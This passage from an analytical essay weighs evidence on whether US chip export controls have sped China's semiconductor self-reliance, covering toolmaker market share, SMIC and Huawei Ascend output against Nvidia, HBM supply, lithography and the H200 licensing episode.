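Chinese toolmakers also gained market share, although estimates of how much differ. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts their share of the Chinese market at 10 to 15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The last two figures match those of the China Semiconductor Industry Association in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives lower figures of 8 percent in 2021 and 23.2 percent in 2025, and forecasts 39 percent by 2030. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* gives 13.6 percent for 2024, about half the industry association's figure for that year.

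The level is therefore uncertain, but the share roughly tripled in both of the longer series, so the rise is probably real. Some of the jump in 2025 may reflect a drop in purchases of foreign machines rather than higher sales by Chinese toolmakers. If factories rushed to buy foreign machines in 2023 and 2024, the rush would have lowered the domestic share in those years, and the share would have recovered once the rush ended.

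Chinese companies now supply about 40 percent of the market for etching and thin-film tools, but they remain far behind in lithography. CSIS thinks the gains probably come mostly from tools for older types of chips. But the countrywide controls targeted advanced chips, so Chinese factories were often replacing machines they could still buy from abroad. They may have feared later controls, or found the Chinese machines good enough and cheaper.

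Chinese firms may also have had no choice but to buy domestic products. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (December 2025) reported an unpublished rule requiring at least half the equipment for new production capacity to be Chinese. According to The Decoder's *China’s semiconductor independence push*, officials usually reject plans that fall short, but make exceptions for advanced production lines where no Chinese tool is available yet. For older manufacturing processes, TrendForce (2026) reported a target of 70 percent by 2027. In 2024 the industry ministry had reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

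These orders complicate Dan Wang's explanation that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the willing private customers earlier plans had lacked, because a chipmaker that already wants Chinese tools does not need an order to buy them. Kroeber could answer that the controls made such orders possible, since it is easier to impose Chinese machines on chipmakers that have seen Washington cut off their competitors. Reuters, in a story carried by GDN Online, did report that the self-reliance push sped up after the United States tightened its rules in 2023, but by its account the state is creating much of the demand.

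State funding has grown too, which fits the effort claim. Bonnet and colleagues put the first national chip fund at about $20 billion and the second, which began in 2019, at $28 billion. The third, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. But the government started the first fund before any of these controls and might well have made the later ones larger anyway. Three funds are also too few to show a break in the trend.

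Recent figures suggest that China is redirecting its chip investment as much as increasing it. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, overall Chinese chip investment dipped slightly in early 2025 while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent.

### The "chokepoints" count

In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* seemed to offer more direct evidence. The article relies on a South China Morning Post report about data from the bank Morgan Stanley, which examined 229 listings between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies. About one in five companies that listed in 2026 worked on a "chokepoint", an area where China depends on foreign technology, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties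 to the chip supply chain.

The headline goes well beyond this evidence. The bank counted companies that were trying to remove chokepoints, and a stock market listing does not show that they had succeeded. The count also has no comparison group, and Chinese officials strongly influence which companies can list. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) explains that Beijing was trying to increase listings of chip and AI companies as part of its self-reliance policy. Regulators can also slow listings down. The exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing accepted 242 applications in the first half of 2026 but only six between July and early November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. That drop does not show that Chinese companies had lost interest in replacing American technology.

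### Weak and negative results

Some trade evidence suggests that the controls had little effect. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched the list of controlled US products with detailed export categories and compared the fall in US exports to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. They expected to find an effect from the controls but found no evidence of one. If the early controls did have little effect on trade, they put little pressure on most Chinese buyers, however badly they hurt Huawei. The study period ends before the much broader rules of October 2022, so the result doesn't cover those.

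Bonnet and colleagues calculate that even the later rules reduced US chip exports to China by only about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have. This average hides large differences, because their trade categories mix ordinary chips with the AI chips that Washington tried to block altogether. An AI company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has a far stronger reason to look for a Chinese supplier than a washing machine maker does.

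Other results point to possible harm. China's exports of the targeted chips fell by about 18 percent relative to similar products, and its exports of targeted tools fell by nearly half, though the tool estimate is only weakly significant. Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese customers bought the output instead, which would fit a policy of replacing imports. But exports would also fall if Chinese products had become less competitive abroad, and this comparison does not show which explanation is right. Replacing a foreign machine with a worse Chinese one also does some harm, even when it counts as a success for self-reliance. CSIS says the government has reportedly told companies to buy Chinese equipment that is less advanced than the foreign alternative.

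The most dramatic negative figure, a 9.8 percent fall in China's official chip output in 2022, is the least convincing. CSIS places the fall after the arrival of export controls, but the broad controls began on October 7, when more than three-quarters of the year had passed. US and European chip exports to China had been falling since the second half of 2021, which suggests that a weak market was already holding back Chinese demand.

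The findings on innovation are more favourable to Kroeber's argument. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to innovate and rely less on US technology. Bonnet and colleagues cite another study, which found that targeted companies that depended on US imports became more innovative. Neither the New York Fed study nor the Joint Research Centre study measures the profits or productivity of Chinese companies, so neither can show whether the companies benefited from these efforts.

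### From effort to capability

There is good evidence for Kroeber's claim that the controls increase China's effort to make its own chips. Listed Chinese companies turned to Chinese suppliers more than comparable companies did, and the flaw in the comparison group probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. The size of the effect across the whole chip industry is much less certain. The national figures for tools, funds and listings reflect both the response to the controls and a policy that was already growing, and no study here separates the two.

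These data provide almost no evidence for or against the capability claim. The domestic share of tool purchases could rise because Chinese machines have improved or because factories are accepting worse ones. CSET expects toolmakers to put some of their new revenue into research and move into more advanced equipment, which could turn effort into capability. But much of the production capacity China added in 2023 and 2024 depended on foreign machines, as SMIC's 7nm-class chips had, so the growth in capacity is weak evidence of better Chinese tools.

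Purchase data also cannot show how China would have done without the controls. Tesla competed with Chinese carmakers, but according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, it also helped its Chinese suppliers become larger and more sophisticated, and those suppliers now serve its competitors. Without the controls, American toolmakers might have helped Chinese chip companies learn in a similar way.

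## What China can make by late 2026

China's progress in chipmaking is easiest to judge in AI chips, where Huawei competes directly with Nvidia and the controls are strictest. In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also far more powerful, so Huawei's output would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

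### SMIC's best chips

According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, and TSMC is advancing too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030. SMIC's phone chips are also still significantly less efficient than those of foreign rivals, as Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

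SMIC has probably increased the quantity of its chips more than their quality. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm-class or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In 2023, one of Gregory Allen's industry sources put its 7nm-class output at about 12,000 wafers a month. If both figures are right, capacity has grown about fivefold in three years.

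How many working chips those wafers produce is uncertain. SMIC does not publish its yield, so outside estimates rest on assumptions. If defects fall at random, yield depends on the area of the chip:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work. Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by making the pieces of silicon in its AI chips smaller. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. At the same defect rate, 35 percent of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. At the lower defect rate that Dylan Patel and his colleagues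 heard of in 2023, 57 percent of the smaller pieces would work.

Even at a 35 percent yield, a wafer would supply about 25 complete Ascend 950s, so Huawei would need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month to make the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects in 2026. That is a small share of SMIC's forecast capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design, and Richard Yu of Huawei has also complained of a shortage. Either the capacity forecast is too high, or phones and other companies' chips use most of the wafers.

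SMIC has benefited from the shortage. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 36 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and its profit nearly tripled. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China. But much of the unexpected demand was for power, memory and controller chips that do not need SMIC's best process. SMIC can also raise prices because its customers cannot take advanced AI designs to TSMC. This is the kind of closed market that Kroeber thinks makes companies complacent, although SMIC could also spend the profits on better technology.

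### Memory and the gap with Nvidia

An AI chip needs memory that can supply data as fast as the chip can process it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI thinks HBM now limits Huawei's output more than anything else. It built its estimate for 2026 by working out how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support:

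| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Half avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using slower memory, which makes them suitable mainly for the stage when an AI model reads a prompt, before it writes an answer. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but the smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors.

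The stockpile should run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much as the Ascend 950. Huawei does somewhat better when chips are measured by how fast their memory moves data, at least in later years. With Chinese HBM alone, its output would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to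 3.2 percent in 2028.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. But distant chips in such a large system share connections, so the software must keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

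### Lithography

In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses to make its best chips. The first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT that year, according to a report by The Information that ChinaTechNews relayed in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, also expects only limited deployment at first.

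These machines are some of the better evidence for Kroeber's argument, since chipmakers had little reason to try them while ASML's supply seemed safe. But five machines a year will not noticeably increase the number of chips China can make, and they may perform worse than the ASML machines they replace.

China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, claiming that 90 percent of its components were Chinese and that it could reach the market in three to five years. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, and a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*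 (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

### McGuire's objection

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Huawei's position shows that the controls work. His paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, argues that computing power is the one important American advantage in AI, because China equals or surpasses the United States in every other ingredient, including researchers and electricity. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times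 as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

McGuire's forecast has held up well. He assumed that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million on aggressive assumptions, and Epoch AI's later estimate falls between the two. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, reports that Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. That will help Huawei, but not nearly enough to change McGuire's conclusion.

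Huawei's own chips are better evidence of the controls' effect than its wide gap with Nvidia, since Nvidia would probably lead even without the controls. A teardown found that the 910C contained silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the silicon through a shell company, despite the controls. Once it relied mainly on SMIC, it designed the smaller 950, which McGuire notes has less total processing performance than the 910C. Huawei therefore made a more powerful chip when it could get foreign parts, which is strong evidence against the claim that the controls have already made China more capable, although Wang's original forecast was for 2031.

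In the CSIS essay *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas also treats computing power as the right measure but is less confident that the controls are already working. Using SemiAnalysis data, he projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. More than half of China's would be Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, including H20s whose delivery Washington later interrupted. Harithas argued that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match its American rivals. He thought one could if that took 100,000 chips, or perhaps several times more, but not if training a leading model takes millions by 2030. In that case, the controls would have their greatest effect years after Washington imposed them.

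### Why good AI models are weak evidence

Wang and Kroeber wrote in 2025 that Chinese AI models were at most six months behind American ones, which still looks about right. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a June commentary, puts them several months behind on industry benchmarks. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate Chinese models as equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners, but rate the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. Strong models therefore do not require strong domestic chips.

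Chinese laboratories can build good models because they also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's computing power. Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total from all these sources at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, but gives that figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

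DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, has had mixed results with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on them, could not finish even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Brookings says DeepSeek optimised its later V4 model to run on Ascend chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4 shows that Huawei's chips are useful, but not that they can replace Nvidia's.

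Kroeber did not treat China's good AI models as proof that the country had solved its chip problem. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the shortage of computing power would end if China solved that problem quickly at home. On Epoch AI's estimates, that will not happen before 2030. Even if China expanded its memory production very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

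### The chips Beijing did not want

The H200 decision was an unusual test of Kroeber's argument because Washington restored some of the supply it had cut off. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began reviewing applications case by case, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power by over 250 percent from its projected 2026 level.

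Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had not sold them any. Chinese officials had held up the purchases, as they had with the weaker H20. They also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*.

McGuire had thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That now looks doubtful, since Beijing still held back when it was offered a better chip. Its reluctance also undermined the case for selling, because the administration had hoped H200s would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, which could not happen without purchases. Emily Harding argued in November 2026 that the arguments for selling chips had misled policymakers.

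Beijing may have refused because the controls convinced Chinese leaders that American supply would never be safe, as Kroeber's argument implies. Or they may always have planned to exclude foreign chips once Chinese ones were good enough, in which case the controls mattered much less. Brookings gives reasons for both explanations. It says Beijing learned from the H20 reversals that Washington would keep changing the rules. But it also says China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments in the early 2000s, long before the chip controls, while its own UnionPay network developed. Kroeber himself told Patel that any successful Chinese government, Communist or not, would want to produce core technologies at home.

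Private companies still seem to want American chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, and Brookings thinks Chinese AI companies would gladly use more American computing power. The state is creating part of the demand for Chinese chips, as it is for Chinese chipmaking tools.

The best evidence would be records of why officials blocked the H200. Without them, researchers could check whether Beijing also pushes out foreign chips that Washington has never restricted. If it does so just as hard where Chinese substitutes are equally good, the controls probably mattered little. If Washington made a binding promise of long-term supply and Beijing then let companies buy freely, fear of a cut-off was probably the main reason it had blocked the H200. For now, the timing slightly favours Kroeber, because Beijing wanted self-reliance for years while still letting companies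 buy Nvidia's best chips. But it may have been waiting for Huawei to offer an alternative.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, also thinks the controls are backfiring. But he says in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Beijing discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips. If so, lifting the controls now might not bring the customers back, even if imposing them was a mistake.

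### What tighter controls would gain

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a September 2026 CSIS report, Charles Wessner thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. This supports a mild version of Kroeber's policy advice, but it contradicts Kroeber's claim that controls speed up China's progress in making its own chips.

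Washington has since tightened the rules again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a new Commerce Department rule that closes a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for five countries where buyers are likely to divert chips to China. On November 23 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, to the Entity List.

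Rhodium Group modelled two possible policies. Under the first, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use in 2030, including foreign chips:

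| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce the larger American lead in both columns. But if Kroeber is right, the policy also affects how fast Chinese production grows. If strict controls led to quick growth and deals led to slow growth, the US would have the same fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy.

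The controls would still have helped the United States earlier. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 it would have twelve times China's computing power under strict controls and seven times under the other policy. Whether the larger lead is worth making China more independent depends partly on how AI develops. If AI systems can soon build their own successors, a lead of a few years in computing power could become decisive. If progress is more gradual, China would have time to catch up, and its greater independence would matter more.
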